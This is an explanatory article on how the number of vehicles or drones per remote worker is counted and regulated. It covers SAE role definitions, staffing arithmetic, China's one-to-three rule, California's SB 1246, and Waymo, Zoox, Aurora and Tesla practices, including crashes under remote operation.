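# Remote operator ratios for robotaxis and drone fleets

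## What an operator ratio counts

An operator ratio is the number of machines that each remote worker covers in a fleet of driverless vehicles or drones. A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver, and a delivery drone is a small aircraft that carries a parcel with no pilot on board. Both still depend on staff in offices, sometimes on another continent, who respond to the machines' requests for help, talk to passengers, watch live video or carry legal responsibility for a flight. The ratio usually takes the form "one operator to N machines". A larger N means less labour for each trip or delivery and less human time for each machine.

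The same fleet can yield very different ratios. A company with 240 robotaxis might employ 260 people to keep them running, with ten of them on duty as remote assistants at 6 p.m. on a Friday. It could truthfully report either more than one worker per vehicle or one worker per 24 vehicles. Readers would probably conclude from the first figure alone that the cars barely drive themselves, and from the second alone that they hardly need people. To interpret either ratio, a reader needs to know what job the workers do and which workers and vehicles the company counted.

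### What the machine does by itself

For road vehicles, most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary engineering standard known as J3016. J3016 defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that can together perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. That task is everything a driver does in real time: steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination or departure time, so a dispatcher who makes those choices is not a driver under the standard.

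When the system fails or meets conditions it wasn't designed for, either a person takes over the driving or the vehicle has to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. Stopping in the current lane qualifies, as does pulling off the road, so a robotaxi can block traffic and still be in a minimal risk condition. A remote worker often helps get it moving again.

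How much a vehicle depends on that worker varies with its level of automation. At Level 4, which robotaxi companies generally claim for their vehicles, the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition with no human help. At Level 3, a person has to respond to an alert, though SAE International allows that person to be remote, connected by radio. The vehicle keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert, but the standard doesn't guarantee that it can then stop safely by itself. If one person stands by for ten vehicles and two alerts arrive together, one vehicle has to wait for help. A Level 4 vehicle that works as designed can wait in a minimal risk condition, but a Level 3 vehicle may be unable to stop safely without that person.

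### Four remote jobs

Remote driving, often called teleoperation, means steering, braking or accelerating a vehicle from a distance. SAE International defines a driver as someone who drives "a particular vehicle", so a ratio of one remote driver to ten robotaxis means that the driver can take over one car at a time while the other nine drive themselves or stand still. One driver is enough if the cars rarely need remote driving, but not if they need it at every construction site.

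Remote monitoring means watching continuously, with a duty to intervene when needed. *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, by the safety engineer Phil Koopman, distinguishes it from other remote work by who must notice a problem. A person who must notice problems and intervene is supervising, while a person who responds to requests from automation that detects problems itself is only making decisions on demand. SAE International makes a similar distinction using the example of a fire alarm, since someone who hears an alarm go off was not necessarily monitoring it. At a ratio of one monitor to ten vehicles, one person must therefore watch ten live scenes, even when nothing is happening. If the monitor divides the time evenly, each vehicle gets six seconds of attention per minute.

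In remote assistance, the vehicle still drives itself, and a person supplies information or advice when the automated driving system requests it, though the system may reject the advice. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for an object too large to drive over; the assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In another SAE example, the assistant draws a path around unexpected roadworks and the car follows it. AVSC (2023), a consortium of automated-vehicle companies, likewise describes the job as guidance without direct control.

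A ratio of one assistant to ten vehicles might be generous or impossible to sustain, depending on how often the vehicles request help and how long each request takes. If ten cars each send a one-minute request every hour, the assistant has ten minutes of work per hour. If each car sends a one-minute request every five minutes, the assistant has two hours of work per hour.

An assistance ratio is easily mistaken for a monitoring ratio. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that the robotaxi company's remote agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle or set of vehicles. Six weeks later, Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) described about 70 Waymo agents as "overseeing" some 3,000 vehicles. A reader who takes "overseeing" literally will picture each agent watching more than 40 video feeds.

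The remaining kind of work is dispatch and customer support. SAE International uses "dispatch" to mean placing a vehicle into driverless service, which software can do for many vehicles at once. In ordinary speech, a dispatcher sends a car to a pick-up point. Support staff help riders who have lost a phone or can't find the car. Whether one such person covers ten vehicles or a hundred, overload would probably lead to a late pick-up or a rider on hold, without affecting the driving. Calls after a collision are an exception, and Waymo has a separate response team for those events.

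### Where the jobs overlap

Companies do not always keep these jobs apart. Seven described their remote staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that its specialists can only advise and have no means of driving a truck. Tesla's staff talk to riders, unlock doors, change destinations and alter a car's path, and as a last resort they may drive the car at up to 10 miles per hour. Staff at the robotaxi company Zoox both monitor the fleet and assist on request, though the company says they are not "in the loop" until a request arrives.

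A single headcount at Tesla thus covers people who work as assistants for most of a shift and as remote drivers for a few minutes of it. SAE International defines roles instead of job titles, so a person may move from one role to another, and changing a destination is not remote assistance even when the assistant does it. This creates a practical problem for ratios, because an assistant who is busy with a rider's complaint is not available to help a car in an intersection, and a ratio of assistants to vehicles doesn't account for the time spent on the complaint.

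The boundaries between these roles also differ between countries. The British standards body BSI (2023) classes watching the road from afar, "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention", as remote driving, so a monitor who must be ready to stop the car counts as a remote driver. BSI excludes such interventions from remote assistance. The European Union's type-approval regulation, as summarised by the French transport directorate DGITM (2024), has a "remote intervention operator", who may not drive. This person may take on the tasks of an on-board operator, which include changing the itinerary and helping passengers, according to the glossary *Automated Driving Roles*. A European count of remote intervention operators can therefore include people doing work that an engineer following J3016 would class as dispatch or support.

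An operator ratio is informative only if "operator" means a human being. SAE International leaves the word undefined, and *Automated Driving Roles* notes that lawmakers in Florida and Texas have made the automated driving system itself the operator for the purposes of traffic law. Under that definition, every robotaxi has exactly one operator, so the ratio would always be one to one.

### The person who answers for a drone

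J3016 covers only road vehicles, and aviation has its own terms. In beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) flight, no one on the ground keeps the drone in view. This affects operator ratios because an operator working from a screen can cover flights in several places, rather than only those within sight.

Under current US rules, each drone flight has a remote pilot in command, who holds a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and is legally responsible for the flight. A ratio of one remote pilot in command to ten drones means that one person is legally responsible for ten aircraft. That pilot may be watching ten tracks on a map, or waiting for an alert while software keeps the aircraft apart, so the same ratio can apply to several of the jobs above, with very different workloads.

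Drones also can't simply stop when they are unable to continue, as a robotaxi can. A drone that stops in the air keeps using its battery, so it must land to end the flight safely, either at its base or somewhere else.

### Which people and which machines

An operator ratio depends on which workers are counted as well as on what job they do. The invented company's 260 workers include 84 dispatchers and support staff and 134 mechanics, cleaners and roadside crew, none of whom can advise a car on how to get around a fallen tree. The other 42 are remote assistants. Ten of them are on duty at six o'clock on Friday. Five of those are handling requests and one is on a break, so four are free to answer now.

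Even a free operator may be unable to take a given request. Waymo assigns each request only to an available agent trained and certified for that type of request, and agents leave the pool as soon as they log out for a break. An idle agent without the right certification is counted as on duty but cannot help the waiting car.

The vehicles also need to be counted by status. The company owns 240. At six o'clock, 160 are operating and the other 80 are charging, being cleaned or under repair. A burst water main has just closed a street, and eight cars have sent requests that nobody has answered yet. Each cell below gives the number of vehicles per assistant.

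| Remote assistants | 240 vehicles owned | 160 vehicles operating | 8 vehicles waiting for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 employed | 5.7 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 on duty | 24 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 4 free to answer | 60 | 40 | 2 |

All nine figures are correct for the same company, job and minute, though the largest is about 300 times the smallest. They suit different purposes. An investor who wants to know the service's labour cost should look at employees and vehicles owned. A manager planning Friday's roster needs people on duty and vehicles operating. A passenger in one of the eight stranded cars cares about the bottom right-hand cell, because four assistants can take four cars while the other four wait.

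Dividing a whole fleet by the number of staff on duty, such as Waymo's 3,000 vehicles by its 70 agents, gives the same type of figure as the 24 in the table. It overstates how many working vehicles each person covers, because the fleet count includes vehicles parked for the night while the staff count includes only people working at one moment. The higher figure suits both companies that want to look highly automated and critics who want to show that staffing is thin.

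Ratios that count only operating vehicles change by the hour, which is a different weakness. With ten assistants on duty, the ratio is one to 16 when 160 cars are on the road, but one to two at four in the morning, when only 20 are. A ratio reported without a time of day may therefore describe the quietest hour or the busiest.

Vehicles waiting for help are the hardest to count from outside the companies. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Waymo wrote that its automated driving system resolves a vast majority of requests before an agent answers, so counting requests would greatly overstate how many vehicles could not continue without a person.

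### From seats to employees

The invented company needs 42 assistants to keep ten desks occupied around the clock. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so each desk needs about 4.2 employees. Dividing the number of vehicles in a round-the-clock fleet by the number of assistants on the payroll therefore makes staffing look at least four times as high as it is at any moment.

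The companies' own rosters give similar figures. Aurora uses 12-hour shifts, with employees alternating between four and three a week. That averages 42 hours, so each seat needs 4.0 employees. Waymo describes three nine-hour shifts a day that overlap by an hour. Filling one seat all week takes 21 shifts, or 4.2 people working five shifts each. The overlaps put two people on duty per seat for three hours a day, which inflates any on-duty count taken during those hours.

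Breaks and leave raise the number of employees needed per seat. Tesla's operators spend about 7.5 hours of a shift in their seats, so at five shifts a week, each seat needs 4.5 employees. An employee who is at the desk for 35 of 40 paid hours and works 46 weeks of the year averages 31 hours a week, which raises the figure to 5.4. The invented company would then need 54 assistants, and its 42 would be too few to keep every desk staffed.

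The conversion applies only to a service that runs around the clock, all week. The shuttle and robotaxi company May Mobility describes shifts from 7:45 a.m. to 6 p.m., and a desk with those hours needs about 1.8 employees even if it opens every day.

### Three views and what divides them

People who agree on these definitions still disagree about what to do with the ratio. Some want the law to cap the number of machines per operator, so that a company cannot keep assigning more machines to each operator as its fleet grows. The robotaxi companies say the vehicle must be safe with no operator at all, which would make the ratio a matter of service quality. A third view, from drone regulation, is that the regulator should approve the whole system, including the aircraft, software, staff and procedures, and limit the size of the fleet.

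These views differ on four factual questions. The first is what the published figures measure, which matters because a legal cap on the ratio depends on how operators and machines are counted. The second is how many machines one person can attend to, and whether any single number holds across different jobs and machines. The third is what happens when many machines need help at once, as the eight cars at the burst water main did. The fourth is whether the operator's answers make the machines safer or mostly get them moving again. The companies' position is strong if operators mostly restart stopped cars, but if their answers also prevent or cause crashes, the number of operators and the quality of their work are safety issues.

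## The case for a legal limit on vehicles per operator

China allows one remote safety officer to cover at most three driverless taxis. In May 2026, California's Senate voted to limit each remote worker to five robotaxis, but the Assembly removed the number a few weeks later. Unions, firefighters and some legislators want such limits because they doubt that companies will keep hiring as their fleets grow.

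### Why supporters want a number

An inspector can check a limit on vehicles per operator on the day a service opens by counting staff and vehicles, whereas crash rates take millions of miles to establish, and by then the crashes have happened. Legislators limit the number of patients per hospital nurse for the same reason. They can't easily measure the quality of care on a ward, so they regulate staffing and accept that it is a crude measure.

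Supporters also want someone to be free when a car gets into trouble. Dave Cortese, the state senator who wrote California's bill, SB 1246, complained that remote staff were "responsible for dozens of vehicles at a time", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). The California Professional Firefighters told the same committee that San Francisco's fire department had reported more than 70 cases in 2023 of driverless vehicles interfering at fire or medical scenes. SEIU California, the service workers' union that sponsored the bill, pointed to a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when some emergency staff waited 53 minutes on hold for help with stalled robotaxis. The delay is a good argument for a staffing rule, but not obviously for a ratio of assistants to cars, because the callers were on a hotline for emergency services, which a company can staff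 separately from the assistants who help its vehicles.

A cap would also slow expansion. Senator Dave Cortese said in *No Driver, No Oversight?*, from his office, that "the pace of deployment is outstripping the pace of oversight". With a limit of five vehicles per operator, a company would need one more operator on duty for every five cars it adds to the road, or about 4.2 more employees if the service runs around the clock. Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000. If a third of those cars are off the road at any given time, a one-to-five limit that counts every car on the road would require 400.

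Waymo says in its letter to Senator Edward Markey that requests for help grow more slowly than mileage, because each software improvement reduces the number of requests per mile. This may well be true, but the companies don't publish their request rates, and a cap would mean the regulator doesn't have to rely on their claims.

The last argument for a limit is accountability, where a ratio contributes least. In *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, David Green, who leads the local union SEIU 721, said that "no company should be allowed to use our public streets without clear accountability". After a mistake, one person who covered three cars is probably easier to identify than one member of a large shared pool, but other rules determine liability. The final version of SB 1246, which Green was praising, contains no ratio and fines the manufacturer.

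Unions also want a cap because it would set a minimum number of remote jobs. *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (Assembly Committee on Transportation, 2026) reports that SEIU argues these jobs should be in the United States because the vehicles replace American drivers. This doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but the particular number chosen for a cap may reflect concerns about employment as much as evidence about attention. The strictest proposal so far is a Minneapolis ordinance that would require a paid driver in every driverless car (Timar-Wilcox, *Minneapolis to consider requiring drivers in automated cars*, 2026).

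### China's limit of three

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles*, published on 5 December 2023, require at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. This ratio applies to taxis that are exempt from carrying a safety officer on board. Buses must carry one, and so, in principle, must trucks. A taxi company may use remote officers instead only if its taxis are "fully autonomous", stay within designated areas and have the city government's approval.

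The guidelines also limit which taxis may use remote officers. They borrow their categories from a Chinese standard that separates conditional, high and full automation, roughly SAE's Levels 3, 4 and 5. Level 5 means a vehicle can drive anywhere a competent person could. Taxis with conditional or high automation must have a safety officer on board. On a literal reading, the ministry therefore allows remote officers only for fully autonomous taxis, while robotaxi companies generally claim only Level 4. Cities that permit taxis with nobody in them presumably read "fully autonomous" more loosely.

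The Chinese safety officer also has more responsibility than an assistant at Waymo or Aurora. Safety officers must know the vehicle's routes and be able to take control of it and handle an emergency, so someone who can only send advice would not qualify. A limit of three vehicles per person is easier to defend for a worker who may have to take over one of them at short notice than for one who answers a question every few minutes.

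Local transport departments may go beyond the national guidelines, so a city can require one officer for every two taxis, or one for each. The guidelines are still a trial version, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had not seen a final text when it published an English translation in October 2025. Practical procedures came later than the ratio. In January 2025 the China Academy of Transportation Sciences, a research institute under the ministry, was still explaining its draft of an industry association standard for how the officers should work, in its drafting notes on remote safety officers for robotaxis (2025).

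### How California dropped its number

SB 1246 initially used the Chinese ratio. The March 2026 version required at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every three robotaxis "at all times", with a civil penalty of $5,000 for each violation.

That fine alone would have been a weak deterrent. Take the invented company from the previous section, with 160 cars operating and ten assistants on duty. A one-to-three rule would require 54 assistants on duty, so the company would have to hire about 185 people to fill the 44 extra desks. If a court counted one violation per day, a year of non-compliance would cost $1.8 million in fines. Hiring would cost more than that unless the new staff each earned less than about $9,900 a year. The bill's more serious threat was that three violations would have given regulators grounds to suspend the company's permit or reduce its authorised fleet.

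In May, Cortese loosened the ratio to one operator for every five vehicles, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 27 to 9, and in June the staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Transportation recommended deleting the ratio. It gave several reasons: research suggested that one person could safely cover more than five vehicles, the technology would improve, the fine was too heavy for a new industry, and the state should first see how companies coped with a new 30-second response rule.

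The committee relied on a study by Bogg and Birrell, which found that people who watched automated vehicles continuously did best with five to seven. Waymo's assistants don't watch vehicles at all, so the study can't show that five is the right limit for them or that a higher limit is safe.

Opponents had already made a version of this complaint. The industry coalition told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill "conflates" remote drivers with remote assistants, and the Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected to imposing the same requirements on both. They were right about this, because there is no reason to set the same limit for a person who may have to steer a car and a person who tells it that an obstacle is an empty bag. But the objection is to a single limit for every job, and setting separate limits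 would answer it.

The point about improving technology is harder to answer, because a legislature that writes "five" into a statute has to pass another one to change it. The usual solution is to let a regulator set and revise the number.

By July, the ratio had been dropped from the bill. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) noted that the bill still defined an "autonomous passenger service vehicle" but no longer used the term.

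### Duties without a number

California now sets performance requirements for remote staff. Since 1 July 2026, a company running vehicles with nobody inside has had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. The person who answers must be able to immobilise a vehicle, get it to move as an official directs, or let the official move it. When an official orders vehicles out of an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet accordingly. The person answering calls must have "situational awareness" of all the company's vehicles on public roads, so the law allows one person to cover the entire fleet for this job.

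The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, adopted rules in April 2026 that also let it respond to failures by reducing a company's daily fleet in a given area, shortening its hours or requiring staff in the cars again. Before then it could only suspend or revoke a permit. The rules give the state some of what supporters wanted from a cap, since it can stop a fleet from growing, but only after something has gone wrong.

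The final SB 1246, signed on 30 September 2026, adds to these duties from 1 July 2028. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), manufacturers must staff their operations so that remote drivers or assistants can "immediately respond to all calls or incidents for which their support is requested". The law excuses them if a vehicle loses its cellular connection because of a wider network failure outside their control. They must also secure enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions identified by their own hazard analysis and planning.

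A duty to respond immediately handles differences in how often cars ask for help better than a fixed ratio does. A limit of five cars per operator would require a company whose cars rarely call to employ more operators than it needs, while a company whose cars call constantly could comply and still leave them waiting. Only a company that leaves cars waiting would violate a duty to respond.

It would do so only if somebody found out, however, and the final law is weaker on this point than it looks. City attorneys can seek fines of up to $5,000 when a company fails to dispatch a technician to the scene, and up to $10,000 when a vehicle obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. Those fines don't cover the duty to staff the remote desks, which is in a different part of the vehicle code. The main sanction for breaching that duty is that the DMV cannot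 renew a permit, or approve its expansion to new areas or conditions, unless the company certifies its own compliance. The March version would have made companies keep records of remote workers' staffing and assignments. The final version requires quarterly records of technicians' response times and of how the company handled emergencies, crashes and stoppages, but no longer mentions records of desk staffing.

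Germany and Japan also regulate the supervisor's role without fixing the number of vehicles per supervisor. Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can shut down the automated driving and approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes when it cannot continue on its own. Since 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has required a supervisor of automated operation, who may be on board or at a remote post. An earlier guideline from Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, written when the country hoped to start driverless services in limited areas by 2020, went further. It placed a driver's legal duties on the person monitoring or operating the vehicle remotely, and expected safety equal to that of a vehicle with a driver inside. Such rules address the demand for accountability more directly than a ratio does, because they attach duties to a particular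 role.

### Bills in Washington

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. Senator Edward J. Markey promised a bill when he published his findings on 31 March 2026. It would set standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, the communication delay between them and the vehicles, and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The list does not include the number of vehicles per operator, and there is no public sign that he has introduced the bill.

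The omission is a little surprising, because Markey's February letter requested any internal policy on the number of vehicles per remote operator (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). Aurora's reply described its training and escalation policies but gave no ratio, and Waymo treated its answer as confidential business information. Markey may have concluded that companies have to report their ratios first, since Congress can't sensibly cap a figure it has never seen.

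Two other federal bills address related issues. The AV Safety Data Act, which Markey's office announced in January 2026, would make companies report mileage, unplanned stoppages and injuries. A bill that Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in July would set national standards to stop driverless vehicles from impeding emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). A third bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, poses the greater risk to state caps. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill, as introduced in February, would override all state and local laws on automated vehicles.

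The most active proposal for a ratio is a revised bill before the council of the District of Columbia, dated 9 November 2026. It would authorise the Department of For-Hire Vehicles to set ratios of remote operators to vehicles, limit the operators' hours and require them to hold driver's licences. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*, describes it as far more cautious about scale than the version introduced in May. Because the department would set the ratios, the council would not have to legislate again each time the technology improved.

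The same bill has a cap of "200 vehicles per operator", where "operator" means the company rather than a person supervising vehicles. Each company may run up to 200 vehicles, and all companies together up to 800, however many people they employ. Even if the council passes the bill this year, Rogers expects no paid service before 2028.

### Meeting a cap on paper

Any limit gives companies a reason to change how they count. For example, a cap of five cars per assistant would require the invented company to have 32 assistants on duty for its 160 operating cars, 22 more than it has now.

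The company could start by changing job titles. It employs 84 dispatchers and support staff, of whom about 20 are on duty at once. If it gave them a tool for advising cars and called them remote assistants, it would have 30 on duty and would almost comply without hiring anyone. SB 1246 would not have prevented this, because it defines a remote assistant by what the person is "able" to do. A better definition would count only people who are waiting for vehicles' requests and are certified to answer them, both of which Waymo's software already tracks.

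Companies could also relabel in the other direction. A law might sensibly cap monitoring but not assistance, because monitoring takes continuous attention. A company could then describe its monitors as assistants with access to live video. Zoox's staff already do both jobs, so the two would be hard to tell apart from a job description. Logs that record what started each intervention would help. If staff often step in before a car requests help, they are monitoring. The company might respond by telling them to wait for requests, which would make the new label accurate but leave nobody watching the cars.

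Idle staff are harder to deal with. Assistants who are on a break or lack the right certification should not count, and login records can be used to exclude them. But a cap can also leave assistants on duty with little to do. If each of the 160 cars needs one minute of help per hour, 32 assistants have five minutes of work each. Few employers will pay them to wait for the other 55, so most will also give them riders' complaints or paperwork, which take them away from the cars. The law could forbid counted staff to do anything else while on duty, which would be enforceable but expensive.

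The count should cover every vehicle on a public road, including those waiting for a tow. If 50 of a company's 160 cars are standing at kerbs, at traffic lights or in blocked streets, counting only moving cars would cut the number of assistants it needs from 32 to 22. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, so such a rule would have required fewer staff just when more cars needed help. California's companies must already monitor the status of each vehicle. China's regulators can count the vehicles themselves, because vehicles there must transmit their location, speed and control mode to the authorities in real time. The required data doesn't include the number of officers at their desks, so inspectors would still have to get that from the company.

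A company that works in several places can count the same person more than once. If it ran 300 robotaxis in each of three states with a shared pool of 60 assistants, each state's regulator would count one assistant for every five cars, although the true ratio would be one to 15. Waymo would raise this problem immediately, because its four sites in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines serve six American cities as one pool. A regulator could require a company-wide ratio, with each worker identified and counted once. A state could instead make the company reserve staff for that state alone, but then assistants in one state would sit idle while cars in another waited for help.

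The last method is to let software answer the cars' questions. SB 1246 defines a remote assistant as a "natural person", so a program can't count as one. A company might still argue that cars whose questions a program can handle need no assistant and shouldn't be counted, or that an automatic acknowledgement is an immediate response. The law could easily block both claims by requiring a record of when a person opened each request and when that person decided. A person who approves a program's suggested answers every two seconds is harder to deal with. Very short handling times in the logs would be a warning sign, but they might also mean that the suggestions are good and the questions easy.

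A regulator could check a ratio with a minute-by-minute record of which workers were available and certified, a matching record of vehicles on the road, and a way to recognise the same worker in two places. Most of this information probably exists already, but regulators lack access to it. Waymo wrote to Markey that it logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle, and that it tracks request rates by city and time of day to plan its staffing. A rule on response times would be easier to check, because an official can ring the emergency line and time the answer without seeing any records.

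### What TÜV SÜD audited

Advocates most often propose independent audits as the remedy for the problem of access. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group that supported SB 1246 in the Senate, asks in its *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) whether a company's safety case, the documented argument that its service is safe, has passed an audit by "competent and qualified independent auditors".

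Waymo has had one audit of its remote assistance. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had reviewed the management of its safety case and its remote assistance programme. According to the letter to Markey, the auditors examined training and how the company put it into practice, spent several days at one remote assistance site, and considered cybersecurity. They also assessed whether the agents' work was remote assistance rather than remote driving. They concluded that the programme followed the best-practice document of AVSC, the industry consortium.

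The audit's check on whether agents drive is directly useful for a cap, because it compares the agents' job label with what they do. The audit offers little help with the rest of a cap. Waymo's accounts of it don't mention any measurement of the ratio of agents to vehicles or of how long cars wait at busy times, any trial of what happens when many cars request help at once, or any check on whether the agents' answers were correct. TÜV SÜD compared Waymo's policies and practices with the industry's own guidance, and a company could pass such a comparison with either 70 or 35 agents on duty.

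To audit a legal ratio, auditors would have to choose the hours themselves, including a Friday evening and a night with a street closure, and compare the login records with the payroll and with the vehicles on the road. They would have to check every site in the pool at the same time, because auditors who visited only one building couldn't tell whether the company had counted the same agents somewhere else.

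## The companies' case that the vehicle must be safe without an operator

Waymo, Zoox and Aurora would object that an audit of staffing levels checks the wrong thing. In their designs, the automated driving system does all the driving at all times, even while it waits for a remote assistant to answer. If no assistant is free, the vehicle waits, finds another way or pulls over. Its passengers lose time and other drivers may have to go round it, but on the companies' account nobody is in more danger. By that reasoning, the number of assistants is a decision about service rather than safety.

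Aurora requires that the safety of its driverless trucks not suffer if a specialist fails to answer a request "for whatever reason". A regulator who accepted this argument would test what the vehicle does when nobody answers and let the company decide its staffing. After reviewing the companies' letters, Senator Markey's office instead found that remote staff "play an important and little-understood role in safe AV operation".

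### How Waymo handles one request

Suppose a repair crew has coned off a Waymo robotaxi's lane, leaving a gap that might be for traffic or only for the crew's trucks. Waymo described what happens in such cases in its letter to Senator Edward Markey.

The automated driving system classifies the scene as ambiguous and sends a question. Waymo says it does this whenever more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed alone. No employee is watching the car, so the company learns about the cones only from this question, unless a rider or bystander calls.

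The request goes to a pool, where Waymo's software looks for a free agent with the right certificate. Some requests are simple questions, such as whether the cabin is clean or the last passenger has got out, while others are for a path around an obstacle.

Meanwhile, the car keeps control of its driving. It may stop, slow down or carry on, and it keeps processing sensor data. For example, a lorry hiding the end of the roadworks might pull away and reveal an obvious route. The car would then proceed without waiting for the agent. Waymo says the vast majority of requests end this way.

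Otherwise an agent looks at the scene and replies, perhaps by suggesting a path through the gap. Waymo says the advice arrives "a matter of seconds" after the request, on average. Markey had also asked for the worst-case time, but Waymo did not give it.

The car checks the agent's advice against the current scene and can accept, delay or reject it. In one Waymo video, a car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter that route. When the road clears, the car backs up to make space, the agent suggests rejoining the road, and the car does so. The agent then returns to the pool, and the next request may come from a different city.

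Remote agents don't help cars avoid collisions, since an answer that takes seconds would come too late. After a crash, the car alerts staff so they can confirm the crash, but it pulls over whether or not they do. Waymo says a car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to stop.

### The Event Response Team and its 2 mph tool

Waymo assigns its hardest cases to its Event Response Team, which consists of its most senior assistants and works only from the United States. The team handles collisions, talks to police and riders, gathers data for reports to regulators and arranges towing. Waymo counts its members among the about 70 agents on duty, so far fewer people are available for these cases than the headline ratio suggests.

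If a car has stopped on a high-speed road in the lane next to the shoulder, a specially trained member of the team can also use a tool to prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), nobody outside the team can move a stopped car. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

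The tool casts some doubt on the claim that an absent operator causes only delay. Waymo calls it an additional safeguard, and the company would hardly need one if a car stopped in a fast lane could safely wait there. Using it would also come close to remote driving, since a person would set the car moving along a fixed line. Nobody has needed it, which is some evidence that the situation is rare. AFP's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the company has "temporarily restricted freeway operations", so Waymo has less occasion to use the tool at the moment.

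### Zoox, Aurora and Motional

Zoox calls its assistants TeleGuidance tacticians. It says that they monitor the fleet but stay out of the loop until a car asks for help. These statements are consistent if monitoring means tracking which cars have stopped or lost their connection, with no duty to spot a hazard before the car does. Zoox doesn't say this explicitly, but it does say that its cars can operate without a connection to TeleGuidance and can pull over by themselves, so a tactician never has to react in time to prevent a collision. On that reading, the tacticians do the same job as Waymo's agents.

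Zoox also tracks how busy its tacticians are in real time. When necessary, it reduces the number of robotaxis available, brings in more tacticians or transfers work to another centre. Adjusting to workload suits quiet and busy hours better than a fixed limit of three or five cars. It also fits the view that staffing is a service matter, since a company may prefer to offer fewer rides than to leave riders waiting in stationary cars. But Zoox chooses the workload at which it takes these steps, and could raise it when demand is high.

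Aurora's requirement is harder for the vehicle to meet, because a truck on a freeway can't safely stop in its lane to wait for an answer. The company's example of a safe response is to pull off the freeway. Nobody at Aurora can drive a truck remotely, so a truck that can't resolve its problem presumably stays where it stopped until someone reaches it.

The robotaxi company Motional uses a variation on Waymo's sequence. Its car comes to a safe stop and sends the agent a question and a proposed plan, and the agent can approve the plan or replace it. In unusual conditions, such as an emergency scene, the agent may also direct a car to move or stop. The automated driving system still carries out the manoeuvre, but if Motional expects agents to do this without a request from the car, part of their job is to monitor the cars.

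### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's operators also wait for requests, and software decides which car each operator connects to. They may drive that car only after trying everything else, including rebooting its systems and moving it slightly forwards or backwards.

An operator can drive the car remotely only if the automated driving system grants access and the car is moving at 2 mph or less, though elsewhere in its letter Tesla says the car must be stationary. The system also checks the connection quality and the vehicle's condition before it accepts commands, and then caps the speed at 10 mph. Tesla says it allows remote driving so that staff can move a car from a "compromising position" without waiting for an employee or a first responder to reach it.

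Waymo and Tesla handle a stuck car in opposite ways. Waymo accepts a longer wait for someone to help in person so that remote staff don't have to drive. Tesla lets remote operators drive, which gets the car moving sooner, but their mistakes can cause collisions.

Such collisions have appeared in Tesla's reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In May 2026, Tesla published accounts of two crashes under remote control, in July 2025 and January 2026. A safety monitor was on board both times, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Also in May, an operator trying to get a car out of a dead-end street in Houston drove it into a hidden tree stump. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports that this was the first crash Tesla formally coded as remote operation.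 Two more crashes in August brought the total to five, according to Lambert's *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (2026). All five happened at less than 10 mph.

Lambert adds that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out the takeovers that went well. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its remote operators drive, so nobody outside the company can calculate their crash rate.

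In more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021, Motorhead (2026), in the analyst's newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, found no description of a remote operator driving at the time of a crash. This supports the two companies' claim that their remote staff don't drive, but it doesn't show whether wrong advice from those staff contributed to any of the crashes.

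### Does the vehicle detect that it needs help?

For an operator's absence to cause nothing worse than a delay, the vehicle must detect that it needs help, be safe where it waits, and reject bad advice. Each of these conditions could fail even if the other two were met.

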